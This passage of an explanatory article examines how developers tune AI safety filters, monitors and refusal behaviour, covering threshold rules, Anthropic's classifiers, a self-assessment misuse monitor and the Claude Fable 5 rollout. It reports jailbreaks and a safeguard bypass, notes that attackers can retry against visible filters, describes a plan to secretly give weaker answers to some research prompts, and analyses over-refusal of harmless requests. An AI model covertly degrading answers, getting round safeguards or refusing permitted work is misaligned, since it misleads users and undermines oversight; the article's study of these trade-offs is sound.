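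The score penalised ranges that were too wide and ranges that missed the true value. When tuning improved this score on validation data, it also tended to improve it on test data with no shift (a rank correlation of 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). Tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of cases with no shift, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift.

The effects under hard shift were often large, but some were good and others bad. One method uses a formula for how quickly the similarity between two cases falls as their measurements move apart. Replacing the default formula with the one that scored best in validation made the method's score 60% better on a dataset of buildings' heating needs and 419% worse on one of ships' engines. As in Larsson's simulations, the data lacked the cases that mattered, so it barely constrained behaviour on them. Worst-group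 tuning would not have helped, because a developer can't compute a score for a group with no cases.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

One objection to worst-group tuning is that it protects only the groups a developer has thought of, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their method needs no group labels for training and only a few for validation, which reduces the labeling work, but somebody still has to know about the shortcut and define the groups in the validation set. They say this may be difficult in real applications.

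As a partial answer, Yang and colleagues propose selecting by accuracy on the worst *class*, such as blond or non-blond, since the developer already has those labels. In their stopping experiment, this lost only 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 15.0 when selecting by overall accuracy. It works well on CelebA because a model that relies on gender will label blond men as non-blond, which lowers its accuracy on the blond class. Blond men are about 6% of that class but 0.9% of all images, so they have over six times as much weight in class accuracy as in overall accuracy. Even so, selecting this way lost 5.0 points on CelebA. The approach should help less when a neglected group is a tiny part of its class, as an unusual kind of dangerous request might be among all dangerous requests.

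Another answer is to look for unknown groups among a model's mistakes. On CelebA, the mistakes that Just Train Twice collected from its first model included 94.7% of the blond men in the training data. Blond men made up 9.4% of the mistakes, ten times their share of the data, so somebody looking through those images might well notice them. But the mistakes also include mislabelled images, so the method in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives extra weight only to sets of images that a simple rule can pick out, such as those with a shared background. When tuned for average accuracy, its two versions classified 52.4% and 55.8% of blond men correctly, compared with 42.1% for Just Train Twice. With some group labels, all these versions reached roughly 80%.

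Even known groups can contain smaller groups on which a classifier does worse. CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, has labels for eight identities that a comment may mention, such as Muslim or female. The standard test has 16 groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each identity. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also gives results for pairs of identities, which bring the total to 72 groups. With the added groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 69.4% to 60.5% for Just Train Twice, and from 70.0% to 63.0% for Group DRO. Because the 72 groups include the original 16, worst-group accuracy couldn't rise and was likely to fall. Still, a developer who looked only at the original 16 would have overestimated how well the classifier handled some comments.

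### Why not tune on the test set?

If the validation data lack the difficult cases but the test set has them, a developer may be tempted to choose settings using the test set. Researchers did this with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its makers rearranged an existing dataset so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A model that ignores the picture and gives the answer most common in training should therefore do badly.

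Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that researchers were selecting models on the VQA-CP test set, and that most published methods relied on knowing how the test set was built. For example, if the usual training answer to a type of question was "no", a method could score well by mostly answering "yes". They beat the best published results on some question types with very simple methods, including one that answered at random.

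If a developer uses this test set to tune how strongly a safeguard pushes a model away from its usual answers, the chosen strength will suit one particular reversal. The same strength could cause errors on ordinary questions, where the usual answer is often right. The test score is also no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data, because the developer has already used it to choose the model.

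It is safer to tune on a separate set of difficult cases and use the test set only at the end. Waterbirds and CelebA each provide such a set, but it has the same four groups as the test set. A high worst-group score on either benchmark is therefore good evidence that a method can overcome a shortcut its developer knew about, but much weaker evidence that it can overcome one nobody had noticed.

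## Setting the threshold of a safety filter

Waterbirds and CelebA have a group label for every validation image. Companies that run chatbots have no such labels for the requests they receive each day, and some people may disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones. The companies still have to decide how readily a safety filter should block a request, usually by setting a single number.

### From a score to a refusal

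A filter is built around a classifier, often a small language model, that scores each exchange between a user and the chatbot. A higher score means the exchange looks more like the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. If the score passes a *threshold*, the system acts, for example by refusing the request, sending it to a weaker model, or saving the exchange for a person to review. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stronger.

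Users usually see a response while the chatbot is still producing it, so the filter has to score unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter scores the prompt, then rescores the exchange as the response grows, and cuts the response off if any score exceeds the threshold. Part of the filter is a *probe*, a simple formula that computes a score from Claude's internal activations. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output over 16 neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words), because one odd token could otherwise block a harmless answer.

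### Where the error rates come from

Production traffic is a good source for estimating the false-positive rate. In a *shadow deployment*, a new filter scores real exchanges without affecting them, and the developer counts how many it would have blocked. If it flags 500 of a million exchanges, the developer can estimate the flag rate (0.05%) to within about 10% of its value. If harmful exchanges are much rarer than flags, almost every flag is a false positive, so the flag rate approximates the false-positive rate and the developer doesn't have to label any exchanges.

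Misses are much harder to count, because they are among the exchanges the filter lets through. If one exchange in 2,000 is harmful and the filter misses 10% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged exchanges to find one miss. Developers therefore measure the miss rate on exchanges they know to be harmful. Some come from *red-teaming*, in which people try to get harmful answers out of the system, and developers write or generate others. The mix of attacks in such a set depends on the testers' skill and instructions, so a 5% miss rate on the set doesn't mean that 5% of real attackers would succeed.

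Red-teaming results also hold only if the filter is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, many through vendors with weak screening, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so the filters could not have stopped a dangerous request there at any threshold.

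### The cost-based rule

If a developer can put a cost on each kind of error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an exchange with a given score is harmful. Blocking a harmless exchange costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)·C_FP. Allowing a harmful exchange costs C_FN, the cost of a miss (a false negative), so the expected cost of allowing is p·C_FN. The filter should block when allowing would cost more:

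p·C_FN > (1 − p)·C_FP, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > C_FP / C_FN

The odds of harm, p / (1 − p), depend on how common harmful exchanges are as well as on the score. By Bayes' theorem, they equal π / (1 − π), the odds before anyone looks at the score, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This is how many times more often the score occurs among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. Substituting gives the rule:

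block when likelihood ratio > (1 − π)·C_FP / (π·C_FN)

With the values from the earlier refusal example, where the prevalence π is 1/2,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1,999/100, or about 20. The filter should block an exchange only if its score is at least 20 times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones.

At this cut-off, p is about 1%, so the filter will block some requests that are 99% likely to be harmless. Blocking them is justified because one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Under this rule, a filter should have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, whenever a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The right width for the margin depends on how much worse a miss is and on the prevalence of harmful requests.

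If the developer tests the filter on a set in which half the exchanges are harmful and treats that set as real traffic, then π = 1/2 and the cut-off falls to 0.01. The filter will then block an exchange even if its score is 99 times more typical of harmless exchanges than of harmful ones. In real traffic, an exchange at this cut-off has about one chance in 200,000 of being harmful. For such exchanges, the filter would make about 200,000 false refusals to prevent a harm only as bad as 100 false refusals.

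A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges can overstate the probability of harm in traffic where harm is rare. If it gives an exchange a 95% probability of harm, and that figure is accurate for its training mix, the likelihood ratio is 19. In traffic where one exchange in 2,000 is harmful, the true probability is just under 1%.

The effect of a wrong cut-off depends on how well the classifier separates harmless exchanges from harmful ones. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for harmful ones. A cut-off of 20 puts the threshold at a score of 2.75, where the filter blocks 0.3% of harmless exchanges and misses 11% of harmful ones. A cut-off of 0.01 puts it at 0.85, where the filter blocks 20% of harmless exchanges and misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful ones. The expected loss is then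 about four times as high as with no filter.

The rule gives a good cut-off only if the estimates of π and C_FN are good. It uses their product, so the cut-off is almost the same for a harm that is ten times rarer and ten times worse. But if the product is ten times larger than the developer thought, the right cut-off is 2 instead of 20. An error of that size is easy to make for something like a biological attack, which is extremely rare and has no agreed value for C_FN.

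### Fixing a budget for false positives

With a *false-positive budget*, the developer decides what share of harmless exchanges the filter may block, sets the threshold to reach that share, and accepts the resulting miss rate. This method requires neither estimate. The table applies both methods to the bell-curve example, still treating one miss as equal to 100 false alarms.

| How the threshold is set | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed | Loss per exchange |
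|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based rule, π = 1/2,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 11% | 0.008 |
| Cost-based rule, π wrongly taken as 1/2 | 0.01 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.198 |
| Budget of 1% | 3.7 | 1% | 5% | 0.012 |
| Budget of 0.1% | 78 | 0.1% | 18% | 0.010 |
| No filter | none | 0% | 100% | 0.050 |

Each budget implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody states it. In this example, a budget of 0.1% suits a developer who thinks a miss is about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, and a budget of 1% suits one who thinks it is about 540 times as bad. Both budgets do reasonably well at the assumed ratio of 100, but a developer who never estimated that ratio could not know that.

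A budget works well for comparing classifiers. If two block the same share of harmless exchanges, the one that misses fewer harmful ones is better, however serious a miss is. A budget works less well when conditions change. If harmful requests became ten times more common, the cut-off based on the relative harm of the two kinds of error would fall from 20 to about 2, but a threshold set by a budget would stay the same.

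A single overall false-alarm rate can also hide which users get the most false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers by setting each to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier built on a much larger model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which the overall 0.1% rate did not show.

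### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first filters of this kind, *Constitutional Classifiers*, date from 2025. The name refers to a written list of rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic used to generate artificial training examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works for many dangerous questions.

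Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2026 successor that scores prompts and responses together in two stages. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange. If its score passes a first threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

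The two thresholds need different data. For an earlier two-stage version, with a small classifier in place of the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. They set the second to a budget of 0.1% on WildChat. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation, so by the cost-based rule that threshold should be much lower. The second stage can wrongly deny a user an answer, and ordinary conversations show how often that will happen.

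Anthropic says the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. In the paper, the 0.05% covers all production traffic, including any harmful requests, so it is an upper limit on false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the 2025 design, with its threshold set on WildChat, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that version, the new system's refusal rate is about a third lower.

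Researchers tested for misses by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight dangerous questions. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused | Computation, relative to the 2025 design |
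|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and response scored together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. But the counts are very small, so the gain in robustness is far less well established than the saving in computation. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage version without a probe, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. At the 2025 design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. These figures assume that each query has the same independent chance of success, which is generous because testers learn as they go.

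Vulnerabilities per query are not a miss rate either, because most queries are failed attempts on the way to a working attack, and a real attacker needs only one that works. The result also depends on who is attacking. Bounty hunters found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

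Cunningham and colleagues also measured misses on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. With refusals on WildChat fixed at 0.1%, the probe missed about 1.4% of these attacks. Combinations of the probe with a separate classifier missed fewer, but they chose each combination's weights on the same exchanges they used to report its result, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. For the combination they adopted, equal weights worked almost as well.

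### A monitor scored against another classifier

In October 2026, Anthropic described a filter that records harmful conversations instead of blocking them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and includes a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

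On Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, a stronger model with detailed instructions, so the true miss rate for potentially harmful conversations could differ from 22%. It could be higher because harm that both systems overlook isn't counted as a miss, or lower because harmless conversations that only the stronger model flags are counted as misses.

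The two systems may well overlook the same things. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic trained Claude to make these assessments using examples produced by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude misses what that model misses. In a test the report describes, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and Claude still caught nearly as many of those cases, including at least 80% of the fraud. Claude can evidently recognise harms that nobody trained it to assess, at least when the stronger model recognises them too.

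Some evidence doesn't depend on the reference classifier. Zhang and colleagues say that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Cases like this show that the monitor finds misuse that other methods miss, but not how much it still misses itself. They also show that misuse can be so concentrated that one account raises the measured prevalence of a harm for the whole service.

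A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks. If one conversation in 2,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 390 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Anthropic can accept this because a false flag doesn't interrupt anyone. The company groups the flags by organisation each day and passes accounts with several high-risk flags to its safety team.

Self-assessment did much worse when used for blocking. According to 凤凰网, it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in Anthropic's tests, because people who can see that a request failed can keep trying other versions. A miss rate measured on past conversations assumes that people will keep behaving the same way, but a visible filter gives attackers a reason to change.

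### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic set and reset the strength of Claude Fable 5's filters under public pressure. On 9 June 2026, it released one underlying model under two names. The general public got Fable 5, with strong filters, and a small group of organisations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5, with fewer. If Fable 5's filters detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*.

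In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. It expected them to catch some harmless requests but to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its main reason for caution was that the model could help with serious cyberattacks, and that attackers and defenders can ask the same questions. In biology, Anthropic was no longer sure that its existing filters, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, were enough against well-resourced groups. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

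A later post, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A companion post from Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as developing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
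- *High-risk dual uses*, such as penetration testing, which are part of normal security work but closely resemble an attack. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to verify who is asking.
- *Low-risk dual uses*, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- *Benign uses*, such as debugging and installing security updates, which the filter should allow, though the margin catches some of them.

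A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which can make a threshold tuned on undisguised requests too high. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so they unlock requests inside the margin but leave the dangerous ones blocked. In the bell-curve example, an attack that lowers the score of every harmful exchange by 1 raises the miss rate from 11% to 40% at the cost-based threshold. At the lower threshold that a 1% budget allows, the miss rate rises from 5% to 25%.

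Fallbacks also lower C_FP, because a user loses less by getting an answer from a weaker model than by getting a refusal. This lowers the cut-off in the cost-based rule and so justifies a stronger filter. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, while developers using the API got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. C_FP was therefore higher for developers who had not enabled it.

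The launch announcement relied on red-teaming for evidence about attacks the filter misses. An outside contest produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. One outside partner tried harmful single-message requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. These results show that the filter was hard to beat, but they come from a handful of testers and don't measure what share of real attacks would get through.

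### What 5% of sessions can mean

The 5% figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons filter, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests.

Most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, though for most users Fable 5 behaved like Mythos 5. If those subjects made up 4% of sessions, every such session could have triggered a fallback without pushing the average fallback rate above 5%.

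Complaints came quickly. The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Fable 5 soon answered the same question normally. The newsletter *AI Waves 13* reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security research group found the model refusing anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. The classifiers also checked files, search results and stored memories, so they could block a request because of text the user had never typed. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8. The CSO article, as reposted on longform.social, includes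 the suggestion that the classifiers were detecting the subject of cybersecurity rather than telling harmless requests from malicious ones.

These are individual reports, mostly from people who work in the blocked subjects, so they are weak evidence of the overall false-positive rate. But they do show where the false alarms occurred, which an average over all sessions can't.

The most heated complaints were about Anthropic's plan to give deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, to prompts that appeared to be about developing frontier language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and the research platform alphaXiv objected that a scientist couldn't tell whether a failed result came from the idea, the implementation or the provider. Anthropic responded the day after the launch by switching to visible fallbacks. Hiding the intervention would also have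 made its false positives harder to find, because users who didn't notice it couldn't have reported it.

### A bypass and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

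Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. By this account, the requests lay inside the safety margin, where failing to block a request does little harm. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier. It announced the classifier and the lifting of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

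The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The 99% covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to block, so it is weak evidence about the miss rate for other attacks. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so readers can't work out how much the change burdens users.

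Under the cost-based rule, a minor bypass should hardly change the threshold, but C_FN depends on whose losses are counted. This miss had led to Anthropic going nearly three weeks without its newest models, a large loss even if the vulnerabilities themselves were harmless. A company that expects one publicised bypass to have such consequences has good reason to choose a stronger filter than the direct harm would justify, and much of the burden falls on its users as false alarms.

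When Fable 5 returned, some users thought it had become less capable. According to a software developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group took a day to work out that the model was the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Narrowing the filters

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic relaxed the filter on 7 August and reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing across its products.

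To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now rarely trigger a fallback. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger one, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

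A developer can reduce false positives by raising the filter's threshold, but the filter will then miss more harmful requests. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless from harmful requests can reduce false positives without missing more. Anthropic's account suggests that most of the August improvement came from greater accuracy, since the company retrained the classifier and says it verified that the new one still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. But the 85% measures only the burden on users, and the announcement gives no miss rate for either the old filter or the new one.

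The September change is even harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity filter. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, this was partly because users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. So some of the reduction came from a decision to allow requests that the filter used to block. That decision may have been right, and security professionals had asked for more freedom to do their work, but the filter may not have become any better at telling attackers from defenders.

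The number of false positives reported for a filter depends on how the term is defined. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable at cyberattacks, but that the filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request that a developer blocks on purpose may therefore not count as a false positive, although the user loses just as much. Anthropic adds that the filter was still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5, a less restricted model.

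A count of false alarms doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Anthropic's September release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), presents the two as the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores reflects the filters. paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filters, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. For people who use the model for command-line work, this gap measures c(s), the average cost to ordinary cases, more directly than a percentage of sessions does.

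A request that the filter catches and sends to the fallback model can still do some harm, though presumably less than it would have done with the stronger model. According to paddo, every successful attack in the system card's own evaluations of the safeguards ran on the fallback model. Counting every fallback as a complete success would therefore understate m(s), the share of harm that remains.

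Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that releases like this one, which pair a better model with changes that address customers' concerns, could become a pattern. This commercial pressure mostly favors reducing false alarms, because customers complain about those, while someone whose request the filter wrongly allows sees it as good service. The Amazon report created pressure for stricter filtering in June, but that took an outside research team and a government order.

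Fable 5.2 still had the margin despite the pressure. On a help page covering all three Fable models, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks. Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. If even the best setting leaves too many misses or makes the model useless to too many people, the developer needs a better classifier, or has to hold the model back until there is one.

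## Setting how readily a model refuses

Filters like Anthropic's work alongside a model, but the model can also refuse requests itself. Developers usually adjust how readily it refuses by fine-tuning it on a mix of refusals and helpful answers, or by pushing its internal activations towards refusal while it writes. They can easily overdo either if they tune it on harmful prompts alone, because such prompts can't reveal *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Everyday requests may also reveal little of it.

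### The mix of training examples

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples. To make a model refuse more, a developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and includes harmless prompts with helpful answers so that the model keeps answering those. The larger the share of refusals in the examples, the more readily the model refuses.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models that can handle Arabic. When trained on refusals alone, three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Zbib and colleagues then tried several mixes of training data for each model and tested them on AraSafe, a set of 12,077 human-written prompts, about a tenth of them harmful. Among the mixes that made a model refuse at least 90% of the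 harmful prompts, they kept the one that made it refuse the fewest harmless ones.

With the mix chosen for each, two models built mainly for Arabic refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. Fanar, for example, went from refusing 74.7% of harmful prompts to 90.0%, and its over-refusal fell from 28.8% to 14.0%. But over-refusal more than doubled for Llama-3-8B and two Qwen models, to between 18.6% and 22.6%. No single mix suited every model. Refusals made up 5% of the chosen mix for four models, but with that share Fanar refused only 79% of harmful prompts.

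Zbib and colleagues offer the 90% target only as an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. Raising it to 95% would have increased over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, and none of Fanar's mixes reached 95%. Small differences around the target mean little, because the automatic judge that counted refusals agreed with human labels on only 88.7% of 300 audited answers.

Even a 90% target can imply that missing a harmful request is far worse than refusing a harmless one. The chosen mix made Qwen2.5-7B refuse 22.5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 10.3 points more of the harmless ones. If one request in 2,000 were harmful and these differences held in ordinary use, the change would be worthwhile only if a missed harmful request were more than about 900 times as bad as a false refusal. The break-even ratio in ordinary use could be much lower, because AraSafe's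 harmless prompts are probably harder than everyday requests. The models refused 8% to 29% of them before fine-tuning.

Counting refusals also overstates the harm that remains. In 44 of the audited answers to harmful prompts, the model had not effectively refused. Twenty-five gave harmful help, but ten were confused or steered the user towards something safe. A rule that requires more refusals therefore raises the strength partly to get rid of answers that did no harm.

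A single setting can also refuse too few harmful prompts and too many harmless ones when people write differently. Zbib and colleagues tested the chosen versions on Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters. None of the five refused as many as 90% of the harmful prompts, and Llama-3-8B also refused 57% of the harmless ones.

The wording of refusals in the training data matters as well as their share. A refusal usually opens with a stock line such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, with and without the stock line. The model answered 71% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones when trained without the line, compared with 39% when trained with it. Removing the line left compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test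 set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim think the stock line teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the user's meaning. Some of the over-refusal that seems to come with a strong setting may therefore come from badly written examples, which a developer can rewrite without changing the mix.

### Adding a refusal direction

Refusal steering needs no retraining. Researchers average a model's activations over prompts that it should refuse, average them over harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a *refusal direction*, r. While the model writes, they add this direction to its activations x, multiplied by a coefficient α that sets the strength:

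x′ = x + α·r

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of raising α. The researchers computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals to write hate speech, to give professional advice or to answer incomplete questions. They steered Google's Gemma-2-9B along each direction on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the 11 directions.

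| Strength (α) | Prompts it should refuse: share refused | Harmless prompts: share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At strength 10, Gemma already refused nearly everything it should, so stronger steering mostly added refusals of harmless prompts. With a direction taken from general safety refusals, raising the strength from 10 to 30 added two correct refusals and 34 false ones. A developer who tuned the strength of this direction on harmful prompts alone would choose 60, where the model refuses every harmful prompt but also 99 of the 100 harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusals.

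These over-refusal rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Joad and colleagues chose half of the harmless prompts from those the unsteered model had wrongly refused. They report 50% for the unsteered model on both measures, which is inconsistent with the lower over-refusal rate at strength 10, so the table is a guide only to strengths of 10 and above.

Weak steering can be more selective. On Llama-3-8B, a strength of 1 along the general safety direction raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 58% and over-refusal from 26% to 31%. At 2.5, the model refused almost everything. The same strength has very different effects on Llama and Gemma. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that the effect of adding refusal directions depends on the model family, and that refusals increased most in Llama models. A developer therefore has to tune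 the strength separately for each model.

Joad and colleagues describe a rule that picks the smallest strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts and over-refusal stays below a chosen limit. Ten of the 11 directions passed the 90% mark at strength 10, so the rule can hardly justify the strength of 100 that the paper reports as Gemma's main setting. *PatchBench* (2026) used a similar rule that maximised refusal of harmful prompts on a validation set while limiting the loss of response quality. Steering still made answers to harmless prompts noticeably worse. A better selection rule can't fully prevent this when the intervention acts on every prompt.

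### A ceiling on over-refusal

A developer can set a maximum for refusals of harmless prompts instead of a minimum for refusals of harmful ones, much like a limit on a filter's false positives. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, did this for a method that edits a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and let only a small part of the weights change. They then multiplied the difference between the copies' weights by a strength factor and added the result to the original model's weights.

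Kasliwal and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 3. They kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal questions, where the boundary is less clear. In the final results for six models and five subjects, over-refusal exceeded its limit in four of 30 cases, by up to 2.8 points. A developer who needs to keep over-refusal below 10% in use should therefore aim for a lower rate when tuning.

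The ceiling applied only to the paper's own method, the weight edit. The rival methods were tuned to refuse a similar share of harmful prompts, and then over-refusal was compared. On crime prompts with Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering refused 90.2% of harmful prompts and 68.0% of harmless ones, while the weight edit refused 90.8% and 2.8%. The edit was clearly better here, since the two methods refused harmful prompts at nearly the same rate. The rates matched less closely for health and legal questions, where the edit refused between 14% and 66% of harmful prompts. Ordinary steering refused at least 39% in every subject, so some of the edit's lower over-refusal on health and legal questions came with more harmful prompts being answered.

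How strict a 10% ceiling is depends on the harmless prompts. The unedited models refused at most 1.4% of the harmless prompts Kasliwal and colleagues used. On the harder set that Joad and colleagues built, even Gemma's weakest setting in the table would have exceeded the ceiling.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

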